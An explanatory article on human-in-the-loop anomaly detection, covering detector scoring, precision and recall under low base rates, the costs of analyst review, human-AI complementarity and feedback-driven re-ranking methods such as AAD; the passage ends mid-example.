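# Human-in-the-loop anomaly detection: how analysts work with and correct automated detectors

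## What an anomaly detector does and what the analyst adds

Anomaly detection is the search for the few unusual items in a large body of data, such as a fraudulent payment, an intruder's program on a company server, a scratch on a machined part or an exploding star in a sky survey. An anomaly detector is a program that does the first part of this search by comparing each item with the rest and marking the ones that stand out. Human-in-the-loop anomaly detection adds an analyst, such as a fraud investigator or an astronomer, who examines the marked items and decides which ones matter. In some systems the analyst also corrects the detector to improve its next selection.

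The basic reason for pairing a detector with an analyst is that people cannot look through tens of millions of records, and statistics alone cannot tell card theft from Christmas shopping.

### From data to a ranked list

Most of the detectors discussed here are unsupervised, meaning that they work on data nobody has labelled. Das, Wong and colleagues, in *Incorporating Expert Feedback into Active Anomaly Discovery*, build on one called Loda, whose arithmetic is simple enough to follow by hand. Loda starts from a table in which each row is an item and each column a measured feature. It picks a number of random directions through the data, each mixing only a few features, and builds a histogram of the items along each direction. An item in a tall bar is ordinary from that angle. An item in a nearly empty bar is surprising. If f₁ to f_M are the heights of the M bars that item x falls into,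 its anomaly score is the average surprise:

score(x) = −(1/M) × [log f₁(x) + … + log f_M(x)]

With three histograms whose bars are one unit wide, an item that lands in bars holding 20%, 25% and 20% of the data scores about 1.5. An item that lands in bars holding 20%, 10% and 0.1% scores about 3.6, more than twice as high, mostly because of the 0.1% bar.

The detector then sorts the items by score, and someone has to decide where to cut the list. Das and colleagues take the top B items, where B depends on how many anomalies they expect and how many items staff have time to examine (the review budget). They expect B to be under 100 for most uses. The number of outliers is therefore partly a choice, as Pruzhinskaya, Ishida and colleagues (2026) also point out in *SNAD*, an account of a project that searches telescope surveys for unusual objects.

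Another way to set the threshold is to use a few known cases. Szklarzewski, George and colleagues (2026), in *From Benchmark Performance to Tool Deployment*, tested 19 detectors on photographs of small metal parts for Los Alamos National Laboratory. They trained the detectors only on pictures of good parts, but chose the threshold using separate pictures that included defects, 10 to 20 for each of three lighting profiles. Even a detector trained without defects may need some examples of them to set its threshold.

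A supervised classifier, by contrast, uses examples that people have already labelled, say as fraud or not fraud, and fits a boundary between them. It is the better tool when examples of both kinds are plentiful and future cases resemble past ones. Anomalies tend to meet neither condition, since they often make up 1% of the data or less and fraudsters change their methods. One answer is to run both kinds of tool side by side. *From Explanation to Action* (Ding, Seleznev and colleagues, 2023) describes ALARM, a system built with the bank Capital One, in which a database of rules catches known frauds while an unsupervised detector looks for new ones. But without labels, the detector has no information about which features matter, so an odd value in an irrelevant column can raise the score as much as one in a relevant column.

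### Outliers and anomalies of interest

An outlier is a statistically unusual item in a data set. An anomaly of interest is an item the analyst wants found, such as an attack, a fraud or a fault. Detectors find outliers, but whether an outlier is also an anomaly of interest often depends on facts that are not in the data.

*Feedback-Guided Anomaly Discovery via Online Optimization* (Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a computer's password file. Programs access it in a pattern unlike that of other system files, so a detector that uses access statistics may rank it as highly anomalous. That ranking is statistically correct, but a security analyst knows why the file is accessed this way and recognizes that it isn't a sign of an attack.

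Das and colleagues write that "not all outliers are anomalies and not all anomalies are outliers". If ordinary behaviour varies widely, many ordinary items land far from the middle of the data. If an adversary imitates ordinary behaviour, the attacks fall in the most normal-looking part, where a detector gives low scores. Das and colleagues see no statistical solution to either problem, so the designer has to choose features that distinguish anomalies from ordinary items.

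Anomaly detectors in every field flag data that is unusual but not what the analyst is looking for. Risca, Lourenço and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Streaming Anomaly Detection with Interactive Explanations and Ensemble Consensus*, monitored the electrical signals of an industrial loom. When the loom stands idle between jobs, its readings fall towards zero, and unsupervised detectors tend to flag the change although nothing is broken. The team had to write a rule that silences alerts when the machine carries no load. In astronomy, the unwanted outliers often come from bad data. Pruzhinskaya and colleagues report that in one study 68% of the outliers they examined were bogus light curves (records of an object's brightness over time). In another, they inspected 2,100 outliers from about 26.5 million light curves and found 104 objects that looked like supernovae, or about one in twenty,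 even though the detector was already adjusting to their labels.

What counts as interesting also depends on the person and the task, so there is probably no universal detector of interesting things to be built. A supernova specialist may overlook a strange feature in the light curve of a pulsating star that a colleague would spot at once. Image faults, usually treated as rubbish, became the anomalies of interest when the SNAD team later set out to build a data set of them. *Fink*, a service that processes telescope alerts, had the same problem when it collected reactions from experts. *Anomaly detection in Fink. I. Discovery, follow-up, and classification of unusual sources* (2026) lists the lack of an agreed definition as a limitation and describes plans for a separate model for each expert.

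### Counting hits and misses

Suppose a detector scores 10,000 items, 20 of which are anomalies of interest, and the analyst can review only the top 50.

| | Anomaly of interest | Not of interest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,940 | 9,950 |
| Total | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |

The 40 uninteresting items on the list are false positives, and the 10 anomalies of interest missing from it are false negatives. Precision is the share of flagged items that are anomalies of interest (10 of 50, or 20%). Recall is the share of all anomalies of interest that the detector flagged (10 of 20, or 50%). The false positive rate is the share of uninteresting items that the detector flagged (40 of 9,980, or 0.4%). F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), which is low whenever either is low. Here it is 0.29.

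The false positive rate in this table is only 0.4%, but four out of five flags are false and waste the analyst's time, because anomalies of interest are so rare that even a tiny fraction of the ordinary items outnumbers them. Some writers also use "false positive rate" loosely for the share of flags that are false, which is 80% here, so it is worth checking which definition a study uses.

Unlike these figures, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on the choice of threshold. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate at each threshold, and the area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen anomaly of interest scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary item, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1 and a random one 0.5. The table gives only one point on the curve. If the detector gave all 50 flagged items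 the same score and all other items a single lower score, the AUROC would be 0.75.

On the loom, Risca and colleagues ran four well-known detectors over the same stream of about 260,000 events. The AUROCs were 97.71%, 45.77%, 11.64% and 7.64%. The lowest was for xStream, the detector that ALARM uses, and its ranking was almost reversed. Risca and colleagues attribute this to detectors reacting to normal fluctuations or missing the faults, though a reversed sign would produce the same number (in the version of xStream that Ding and colleagues describe, low raw values mark the unusual items). Reversing the ranking would have given a good detector, but nobody could have known that without labels. The spread in scores is a more useful finding than the order of the detectors, which is weak evidence of how they would do elsewhere because the stream held only three anomalous episodes from one machine.

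AUROC has a drawback for judging detectors that work with analysts, because it rewards correct ordering of the whole list when the analyst will read only 50 lines. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) is a survey of tools that sort security alerts. It calls the standard metrics necessary but insufficient and recommends measures tied to the number of alerts an analyst can handle in a day.

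### Exploring, correcting and validating

In the simplest loop, the detector scores every item, and the analyst examines the top-ranked one and labels it as of interest or not. The detector then adjusts its scores to fit the label, which may change the order. The analyst moves on to the new top item, and the process repeats until the review budget runs out. Das and colleagues and Siddiqui and colleagues both use this loop but adjust the scores with different mathematics.

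Many systems let analysts do more than confirm or reject a flagged item. For example, analysts can explore the data around it to find out why it stands out. *Combining Exploratory Analysis and Automated Analysis for Anomaly Detection* (Shah, Abualhaol and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype from about 2017 that monitors the Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to tell each other which internet addresses they can reach. Shah and colleagues replayed an incident from 2008, when Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube for its own customers and accidentally cut off users around the world for about two hours. On the dashboard, the number of routing updates stays low for most of the day and then jumps. An analyst can zoom in on the jump, or select only the unusually long routes, and see which network the announcements came from.

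None of that changes the detector unless the analyst turns a finding, such as the usual range of route lengths, into a new threshold or rule. In some programs, though, exploration itself is feedback. *The human is the loop* (Endert, Hossain and colleagues, 2014) describes ForceSPIRE, a text-analysis program in which the user drags two documents closer together on the screen. The program works out which shared features would explain the move and rearranges the other documents to match. Tools for anomalies had mostly not gone that far by 2019. *Visual Analytics of Anomalous User Behaviors* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2019) reviewed more than 150 papers and found that exploration was the most common kind of interaction, and that only several of the tools let analysts change thresholds, query settings or feedback.

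Correcting the detector is feedback in the strict sense, and methods differ in which part of the detector the analyst changes. Labels usually change the weights the detector gives its features or components, but some methods use labels to move the threshold and leave the scores unchanged. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) proposes editing the detector's stored representation of normal data, so that a quality engineer can fix a particular mistake without retraining. Analysts can also write rules. After the loom's first fault, an expert kept a rule that combined excessive current with a drop in voltage. The second fault showed a distorted current without the voltage drop, so the team added a rule for that, and the two rules together covered the third fault.

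Corrections need not take effect immediately. *Sintel* (2022), a framework for monitoring signals such as those from satellites, stores experts' annotations in a database and updates its model weekly, which its developers judged sufficient for the satellite company they worked with. Corrections also tend to be lopsided. *Open Challenges in Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) points out that people label the false positives they receive but not the false negatives, because no alert brought those to their attention. A detector that adapts to this feedback therefore learns much more about what to stop flagging than about what it missed.

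Validating means confirming or rejecting a result before anyone acts on it. At Los Alamos the software outlines a suspected defect, and the inspector accepts it, rejects it or redraws its boundary. The inspector still makes the decision about the part. The verdict affects the detector only if someone saves and uses it. Szklarzewski and colleagues designed their system so that finished inspections can be used to retrain it.

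Analysts can make mistakes when they validate a detector's results. An anomaly of interest that the analyst dismisses is a false negative, whatever its score. *Sequential Feature Explanations for Anomaly Detection* (2015) points out that success depends on both the detector's precision and the analyst's ability to recognise an anomaly. Analysts may miss one because it has too many features to consider thoroughly, or because they have too many alerts to review. Shah and colleagues recall that in the 2013 breach at the retailer Target, the monitoring systems detected many of the key intrusion attempts, but the overwhelmed analysts missed the warnings.

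Many systems that carry the name "human-in-the-loop" pass nothing back at all. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, argue that the phrase mostly serves to reassure. A person looks at the output of a finished model, a decision goes out, and no path leads back. They accept the word "loop" only for systems that learn from the person, and say that these are nowhere near deployment where decisions have serious consequences. That last claim seems too strong. Ndichu and colleagues found a few field studies in security operations that record analysts' decisions to improve later filtering. But their overall count supports the complaint: of 87 core studies, 55 automated the screening with no feedback while running, 25 supported an analyst who made the decision, and 7 had person and system adapt to each other. (They did not have a second rater check this classification.)

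Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, raise another objection to the label, that it hides who is in charge. In their usage, a human-in-the-loop system makes the decisions with guidance from people, while in an AI-in-the-loop system the person decides and the software assists. Precision and recall capture much of how well a system decides, but much less of how well one advises, because the result then depends on what the person does with the advice.

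### Better detection and justified trust

The value of pairing an analyst with a detector depends on whether the two together detect anomalies better than either does alone, and on whether the analyst's trust in the detector is justified.

*Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022), a study of content moderation, uses the term "complementary performance" for cases where the combination of people and AI beats both the AI alone and the manual approach. This is a demanding standard. Wilson and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of over a hundred studies, in which such combinations did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses appeared in decision tasks, a category that includes judging flagged items.

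Many evaluations do not compare results with and without the analyst. In the loom study, the AUROC rose from 97.71 for the best single detector to 99.46 for an automatic combination of all four, before the experts edited the rules. Risca and colleagues say the edited output was cleaner, easier to interpret, and recovered anomalies that had been masked, but they give no AUROC for it.

Trust differs from reliance, which is how far an analyst's decisions follow the detector's output, regardless of how much the analyst claims to trust it. Trust is justified to the extent that the analyst follows the detector when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong. Automation bias is following the detector's verdict even when other available evidence contradicts it. The opposite failure is dismissing correct alerts. Asking analysts whether they trust the tool will not reveal either failure. According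 to *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026), giving feedback in itself affects how accurate people believe a system to be and how much they trust it. An analyst who has spent a month correcting a detector may well feel differently about it, even if the detector has not improved.

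## Theory: when adding a reviewer should help

The effect of adding a reviewer on precision and recall can be calculated from how common the anomalies of interest are and how accurate the detector and the analyst are. The result depends heavily on what happens to items the analyst never looks at.

### Why most alerts are false

Let b be the base rate, the share of all items that are anomalies of interest. Let r be the detector's recall and f its false positive rate. Out of N items, bN are anomalies of interest and the detector flags rbN of them. The other (1 − b)N are ordinary, and it flags f(1 − b)N of those. Precision is the true flags divided by all the flags, and N cancels:

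precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

Suppose a company's computers produce a million events, 100 of which belong to attacks, and the detector has a recall of 0.95 and a false positive rate of 0.01. It flags 95 of the attack events and 1% of the 999,900 ordinary events, which is 9,999. The analyst receives 10,094 alerts, and fewer than one in a hundred comes from an attack.

Better recall would hardly help, because a detector that caught all 100 attacks would still have a precision of only 1%. Cutting the false positive rate to 1 in 1,000 would raise precision to almost 9%. For half the alerts to be real, the rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500.

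Stefan Axelsson made this argument about software that searches computer logs for break-ins in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). The fallacy is people's habit of ignoring the base rate when they judge what a positive result means. Axelsson imagined a small site with a few dozen users, a million log records a day and two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in about ten records. That makes the base rate 1 in 50,000. With a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, two thirds of the alarms would be real if recall were perfect, and 58% would be real if recall were 0.7. But at a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only 2% of alarms would be real, and the site's one security officer would get about 100 false alarms a day.

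A security officer might have time to check 100 alarms, but Axelsson worried that the officer would learn to ignore them. The evidence for this part of the argument was weaker, because nobody had yet tested it in experiments on security staff. Axelsson relied on research in power stations, mills and ships, which suggested that most operators stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

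Axelsson also compared the requirement with published test results. The anomaly detectors had false alarm rates several orders of magnitude too high, while some tools that matched known attack patterns came close to meeting the requirement. Those results are very old, but the formula still applies. Ndichu and colleagues cite a recent measurement at one large site where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks.

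The base rate also depends on what counts as one item. Axelsson treated ten log records as one event. Grouping a hundred records into each event would leave the same two intrusions among a tenth as many events, so the same false positive rate would produce a tenth as many false alarms. This is one reason for security tools to merge related alerts before anyone reads them.

### Review as a second stage

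Now suppose that an analyst reviews every alert and nothing else, confirming 90% of the real ones and 5% of the false ones. An attack is caught only if the detector flags it and the analyst confirms it, so

final recall = detector recall × analyst recall on flagged attacks

Here that is 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. The false positive rates also multiply, giving 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005. The last row below adds a second, equally accurate analyst who checks what the first confirmed.

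| | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | False positives | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 95 | 5 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| With one analyst | 85.5 | 14.5 | 500 | 15% |
| With two analysts | 77 | 23 | 25 | 75% |

One review removes 95% of the false positives, but most of the alerts the analyst confirms are still false, because attacks are rare even among the alerts. Each further review raises precision but misses more attacks. An analyst can at best confirm every attack the detector flagged, so reviewing only flagged items can't raise recall. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) point out in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* that doctors face the same limit when they require two positive tests before making a diagnosis.

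The multiplication is exact if the analyst's recall is measured on the attacks that the detector flagged. If it comes from a general test of the analyst's skill, the analyst and the detector must also err independently. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* describes this assumption as common in medicine because it simplifies the mathematics. The assumption can be badly wrong. Fanshawe and colleagues give results for 1,309 patients who took the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. Among the 1,299 without cancer, 129 tested positive the first time and 111 the second. If the errors had been independent, about 11 people would have had two false positives, but 63 did.

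Repeating an identical test is an extreme case, but an analyst who looks at the same features as the detector will probably find many of the same ordinary events suspicious, and so will remove fewer false positives than the table suggests. Shared errors help recall, however. If the same attacks are easy for both to detect, the analyst will recognize a larger share of the flagged attacks than of attacks in general.

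Adding a second stage is also a reason to set the detector's threshold lower than if it worked alone, because an analyst can remove a false positive but can't recover an attack that the detector never flagged. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change* (Gass, 2020) describes the same order in disease testing, with a sensitive test first and a more specific one to confirm. If the first test has a recall of 0.95 and a false positive rate of 15%, and the second has 0.80 and 1%, then together they have a recall of 0.76 and a false positive rate of 0.15%, assuming independence.

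The analyst's workload limits how much adding a reviewer helps. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled an alarm and its operator as a single system in which both receive noisy, partly overlapping information. They found that the threshold at which the alarm performs best on its own, which is the usual choice, is not the one at which the whole system performs best. The best threshold for the system depends on how the operator responds to alarms and how busy the operator is.

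### Sampling unflagged items and learning from feedback

Recall can rise above the detector's own if the analyst also looks at unflagged items. If the analyst examines a share s of them at random, with the same recall a for both kinds of item, then

final recall = a × [r + s(1 − r)]

For rare anomalies, s would have to be enormous. In the example, only five of the 989,906 unflagged events are attacks, or about one in 198,000. An analyst who doubled the workload by sampling 10,000 unflagged events a day would come across a missed attack about once every 20 days.

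The sample also lets the analyst estimate what the detector misses. Without it, the analyst sees only the flagged attacks and can't calculate the detector's recall. Fanshawe and colleagues warn that accuracy estimates are biased when the people who get the definitive test are mostly those who tested positive. But with one missed attack in 198,000 events, estimating recall would take a very large sample.

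Checking unflagged cases is much more worthwhile when errors are common and the analyst has some idea where to look. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated staff who check food-assistance payments in the United States before they go out. A language model would read each case file and flag discrepancies, such as wages that don't match a payslip, but it couldn't flag income the applicant never reported. In 27 jurisdictions, errors made up at least 6% of the money paid, the level at which states must start sharing the cost of benefits. Checking only the flagged cases brought 19 of them below 6%. When staff then also checked unflagged cases, starting with those a separate statistical model rated as riskiest, the number rose to 26.

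The study simulated a language model's flags without having a model read any files. Chohlas-Wood assumed that the model would flag 80% of the errors visible in the documents and that 80% of its flags would be correct. The result for reviewing only flagged cases ranged from 14 to 27 jurisdictions, depending on which kinds of error counted as visible. The simulation therefore supports reviewing unflagged cases mainly where the detector has a known blind spot.

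Feedback can also raise final recall, because it changes the detector's own recall and false positive rate. The gain can be large even if only the false positive rate improves. Suppose the analyst has time to review only 1,000 of the 10,094 alerts, picks them at random and leaves the rest. The analyst will see about nine attacks and confirm eight or nine, so final recall is under 9%. If feedback then cuts the false positive rate from 0.01 to 0.001 without changing the detector's recall, there are only 1,095 alerts, and the analyst will confirm about 78 attacks in the same 1,000 reviews.

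Feedback can also make a detector worse. At full review, this analyst wrongly dismisses nine or ten real attacks for every million events. A detector that learns from those labels may stop flagging similar attacks, which would lower its recall. The drop won't be visible if only flagged items are labeled.

### How much to review

In the last example, nobody acted on the alerts that the analyst had no time for. Some security systems act without waiting for an analyst, for instance by blocking a connection, and then review has quite different effects. Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense*, modelled a system of this kind. Three detectors watch a network, its computers and its industrial equipment, and an alert goes out if any of them flags an event. Together they flag 98.4% of attacks and 14.3% of ordinary events. The analyst reviews a random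 share p of the alerts, with a recall of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.05, and the system acts automatically on the rest:

final detection = 0.984 × [0.90p + (1 − p)]

final false alarms = 0.143 × [0.05p + (1 − p)]

As p rises from 12% to 100%, the share of ordinary events that trigger false alarms falls from 0.126 to 0.007, but the share of attacks detected also falls, from 0.971 to 0.885. Review lowers detection because analysts have a one in ten chance of dismissing each real attack they review, while Aljumaily and colleagues assume that automatic action always stops an attack that skips review.

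The last two columns below apply the same figures to a system that ignores unreviewed alerts.

| Share of alerts reviewed | Detection, rest acted on | False alarms, rest acted on | Detection, rest ignored | False alarms, rest ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 0.971 | 0.126 | 0.106 | 0.001 |
| 25% | 0.959 | 0.109 | 0.221 | 0.002 |
| 100% | 0.885 | 0.007 | 0.885 | 0.007 |

If the system takes no action on unreviewed alerts, reviewing more of them catches more attacks. The finding that review lowers detection therefore depends on the system acting automatically, and it doesn't apply to a team whose unread alerts expire.

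In Aljumaily and colleagues' equations, detection and false alarms both change linearly as p rises. If each missed attack and each false alarm does a fixed amount of harm, the best choice is therefore always at one end of the range of p. The equations don't support the paper's conclusion that the best amount of review lies somewhere between none and all. In the paper's example, 2% of events are attacks. For every 10,000 events, going from 12% to full review misses about 17 more attacks and prevents about 1,170 false alarms. Leaving aside the analyst's pay, full review is better if a missed attack does less harm than about 68 false alarms. Otherwise, it's better to review as little as possible.

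In a more realistic model, it could be best to review only some of the alerts. Analysts may get less accurate as their workload grows, an effect that Aljumaily and colleagues say they left out. Analysts could also review the doubtful alerts instead of a random selection and leave the clearest to be handled automatically, which would remove many false alarms with fewer missed attacks.

### Why the errors have to differ

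The usual argument for pairing people with detectors is that detectors can process large volumes of data, while analysts can supply context that the detectors lack. Shah and colleagues add that automated rules work well in stable conditions but go out of date as networks change, whereas people exploring the data can spot new patterns.

But different strengths help only if they lead to different errors. If the analyst is wrong about every item that the detector gets wrong, no way of combining their verdicts can correct those items. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, worked out what else the pair needs. Suppose the final decision follows the person and the machine whenever they agree. Then the pair is more accurate than either alone if, and only if, two things hold:

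- When the final decision sides with the person against the machine, the person is right more often than wrong.
- When it sides with the machine against the person, the machine is right more often than wrong.

A reviewer and detector working together can differ from the detector alone only where the final decision follows the reviewer's judgment instead of the detector's. They are therefore more accurate than the detector exactly when those decisions correct more errors than they introduce. The same reasoning applies when comparing them with the reviewer alone.

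Accuracy is a poor goal for rare anomalies, though, because it counts a missed attack and a false alarm as equally bad. In the million-event example, the detector alone makes 10,004 errors, and the analyst would make about 50,000 if they could read every event. The two-stage system is the most accurate, with about 515 errors, but it misses 14.5 attacks, while the detector alone misses five.

Campagner and colleagues checked their conditions against seven sets of medical diagnoses, in which clinicians gave an answer, saw the advice of a real or simulated AI system and then made a final decision. In three of the seven, the final decisions were more accurate than either the clinicians or the AI alone. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, who were wrong more often than right when they went against it. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest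 that a strong AI system discourages people from correcting it.

The studies' own counts suggest instead that these failures came mostly from reviewers' reluctance to change their answers. In a study of knee scans, radiologists who were right at first kept their answer against wrong advice in 202 of 223 cases. When they were wrong at first and the advice was right, they still kept their answer in 238 of 284 cases. The other three failures show the same pattern. Asking for an answer before showing the advice may have encouraged reviewers to stick to it.

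There is no general answer to how much people's errors differ from a machine's. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), committees of people scored 62.5% and a language model scored 65.3% on the same items. They failed on different items, so picking the correct answer whenever either had it would have scored more than ten points above either alone. Actual methods of combining their answers captured little of that gain.

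Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, found much more overlap in forecasting. On questions about future events, the correlation between human errors and those of the language model GPT-5 was 0.96, where 1 would mean they rose and fell exactly together. For predictions of social science experiment results, it was 0.22. Neither study tested an anomaly detector. A detector that works from network statistics may well make less humanlike errors than a language model does.

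Byun and Wilder also showed that the condition gets stricter when people don't know how good the machine is. If they know exactly how its output relates to the truth, any information it adds can improve their estimates. If they know only that its output is somewhat related to the truth, they can guarantee an improvement when its errors tend to go in the opposite direction from their own. When the errors tend to go in the same direction, the machine must be more accurate, or the person less accurate, to guarantee an improvement. This is a reason to record how often each kind of alert turns out to be real.

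*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion. It proves that a fixed rule for combining two parties' probability estimates can do worse than the less accurate party, unless the rule almost always defers to the same party or more is known about how their predictions relate. Collaboration can work when one party steps in only after the other has made an obvious error, much as an analyst does when dismissing an alert caused by a planned software update.

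People may also misjudge how much new information they are getting. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models someone who ignores the overlap between their own evidence and the machine's, and so counts some of it twice. As the overlap grows, the pair outperforms both the person alone and the machine alone over a narrower range of machine ability, and beyond a certain overlap it never does. An analyst makes this mistake by treating a traffic spike as independent confirmation of the alert it triggered.

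### When review pays

Whether review is worth its cost depends on how much harm a missed attack and a false alarm each cause. Chohlas-Wood assumes that a reviewer of food-assistance cases costs $40 an hour and spends five minutes on each flag, or $3.33 per flag. Security alerts may take much more or less time, so these figures are only an example.

Reviewing all 10,094 alerts from the million events would take 841 hours and cost about $33,600. Suppose that stopping an attack saves V dollars and that each false alarm acted on, such as locking an innocent user's account, costs $20. With the analyst from before, the net gains over ignoring every alert are:

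- Review every alert: 85.5V − $33,600 for the reviews − $10,000 for 500 false alarms
- Act on every alert automatically: 95V − $200,000 for 9,999 false alarms

| Saving per attack stopped (V) | Review every alert | Act on every alert |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | −$27,000 | −$181,000 |
| $2,000 | +$127,000 | −$10,000 |
| $50,000 | +$4.23 million | +$4.55 million |

If a missed attack costs less than about $510, ignoring the alerts is cheapest. Between $510 and about $16,500, review is cheapest. Above that, automatic action is cheapest, because the nine or ten attacks that the analyst wrongly dismisses cost more than the false alarms that review prevents.

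These are averages over all the alerts, but the team can treat alerts differently. If unreviewed alerts are ignored and an attack costs $2,000, reviewing one more alert is worth the cost as long as its chance of being real is above roughly 1 in 415. A team with enough staff should work down the ranked list until the chance falls to that level, which could mean lowering the threshold. A team without enough staff should start at the top and stop when it runs out of time.

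A better detector makes review cheaper, but it also strengthens the case for automatic action. If the false positive rate falls to 0.001, reviewing alerts is better than ignoring them when an attack costs more than about $54, but automatic action is better than review when an attack costs more than about $1,600.

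## Simulated analysts: re-ranking anomalies from yes-or-no labels

Feedback can help an analyst find more anomalies of interest with a fixed amount of reviewing. The simplest feedback is a yes-or-no label on a single item. Researchers have tested most methods of learning from these labels on simulated analysts, which are programs that look up the known correct answer in place of a person. These tests show how much a detector can gain from accurate labels. It may gain less from the labels of a tired or uncertain person.

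### The isolation forest

Most of these methods start from the isolation forest, a detector that Fei Tony Liu, Kai Ming Ting and Zhi-Hua Zhou introduced in 2008. It measures how easily random cuts separate an item from all the others. To build one tree, the program picks a random feature and a random threshold between that feature's lowest and highest values, then splits the items at that threshold. It splits each resulting group in the same way until every item is alone.

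With five payments of $10, $20, $30, $40 and $1,000, the first threshold can fall anywhere between $10 and $1,000, so it has a 97% chance of falling above $40 and isolating the largest payment immediately. Isolating the $20 payment takes at least two thresholds, one on either side of it, and usually three or more, because the first one usually isolates the $1,000 payment.

A single tree depends heavily on chance, so the detector builds many trees, typically 100, each from a random sample of 256 items, and averages the number of cuts each item needs. Outliers need few cuts, so the anomaly score is the negative of this average, and a higher score means a more unusual item.

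Each cut creates two branches, each leading to a smaller box-shaped region of the data. In an isolation forest, every step into a smaller box lowers an item's score by the same amount. Das, Wong and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Incorporating Feedback into Tree-based Anomaly Detection* that a program can instead give each box its own weight. If an analyst rejects an item, the program can then lower the scores of other items in the same boxes without changing the scores of items elsewhere.

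### Active Anomaly Discovery

The method they used to set the weights came from earlier work on Loda, the detector that averages an item's surprise over many histograms. Das and colleagues introduced it in 2016 as Active Anomaly Discovery (AAD). Ordinary Loda gives every histogram the same weight. AAD gives each one its own:

score(x) = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_M z_M

Here z₁ to z_M are the item's surprises in the M histograms. Feedback can reduce the weight of a histogram that mostly reflects an irrelevant feature. In the isolation forest version, the z values record which boxes the item falls into, and the rest of the method is almost the same.

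AAD shows the analyst the top-ranked unlabelled item, and the analyst labels it. AAD then computes new weights from all the labels so far, re-ranks the remaining unlabelled items and repeats.

To choose the weights, AAD needs a rule for where labelled items belong in the ranking. It assumes that a small share τ of the data, 3% by default, belongs at the top. Let q be the score at that cut-off, which in a list of 2,000 items is the score of the 60th. Labelled anomalies should score at least q and labelled normal items should score less. An item on the wrong side adds a loss equal to its distance from the cut-off:

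- q − score(x), if x is a labelled anomaly that scores below q
- score(x) − q, if x is a labelled normal item that scores q or more
- 0 otherwise

Let L_A(q) be the average loss over the labelled anomalies and L_N(q) the average over the labelled normal items. In the 2017 version, the program looks for the weights w that minimise

C_A × L_A(q) + L_N(q) + C_ξ × [L_A(q′) + L_N(q′)] + ‖w − w₀‖²

The first two terms push labelled anomalies above the cut-off and labelled normal items below it. C_A is 100, so a misplaced anomaly matters far more than a misplaced normal item. If q is 5 and there is one label of each kind, an anomaly that scores 4.2 adds 80 to the total, while a normal item that scores 5.8 adds 0.8. Averaging within each kind also prevents fifty normal labels from outweighing two anomaly labels.

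The bracketed term compares the labelled items with the item that was at the cut-off in the previous round. The program fixes q at its value from that round, but an item's rank depends on how the others score under the new weights. The term therefore uses q′, the cut-off item's score under the new weights. Das and colleagues gave this term a tiny weight, C_ξ = 0.001, because a very large one concentrates the search where the analyst has already found anomalies and discourages exploration.

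The last term is the squared distance between the new weights and the equal weights w₀ that the detector started with. The original detector already works reasonably well, and this term keeps a few labels from changing it drastically. It also rules out the useless solution of setting every weight to zero.

The 2016 version used a stricter rule instead of the bracketed term, penalising every labelled normal item that scored higher than a labelled anomaly. An analyst may reject dozens of items before finding a first anomaly. Until then, the rule treated the item at the cut-off as a labelled anomaly, so the program could learn from rejections alone.

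AAD slows down as labels accumulate because it reprocesses all of them in every round. On a set of 3,251 thyroid records, the 2017 version took less than a second to update after the first label but about 40 seconds once there were 100.

### A simpler update

Siddiqui and colleagues replaced this calculation with one that needs only simple addition and has a single setting. They attach a weight to every branch in the forest and treat it as the cost of crossing that branch. For an item x, φ(x) is a long list with a 1 for each branch that x crosses and a 0 for every other branch. The score is

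score(x) = −w·φ(x)

where w·φ(x) is the sum of the weights on the branches that x crosses. All weights start at 1, so the first ranking is exactly that of the isolation forest.

Let y be +1 if the analyst labels the top item an anomaly and −1 if the label is normal. The simplest loss that Siddiqui and colleagues tried, the linear loss, is

loss = −y × score(x) = y × w·φ(x)

The loss is low when an anomaly has a high score or a normal item has a low one. After each label, the program moves the weights one step in the direction that reduces the loss fastest:

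new w = w − η × y × φ(x)

The learning rate η sets the step size, and the main experiments all used η = 1. A normal label therefore adds 1 to the weight of each branch the item crossed, and an anomaly label subtracts 1. Every other weight stays the same.

This example uses a forest of two trees and three items, A, B and C. A crosses two branches in each tree. B crosses three branches in each tree, the first of which it shares with A. C crosses seven branches in total across the two trees and shares none with A. The scores below are totals over both trees.

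| Item | Branches crossed | Shared with A | Score at the start | Score after a normal label on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | −4 | already reviewed |
| B | 6 | 2 | −6 | −8 |
| C | 7 | 0 | −7 | −7 |

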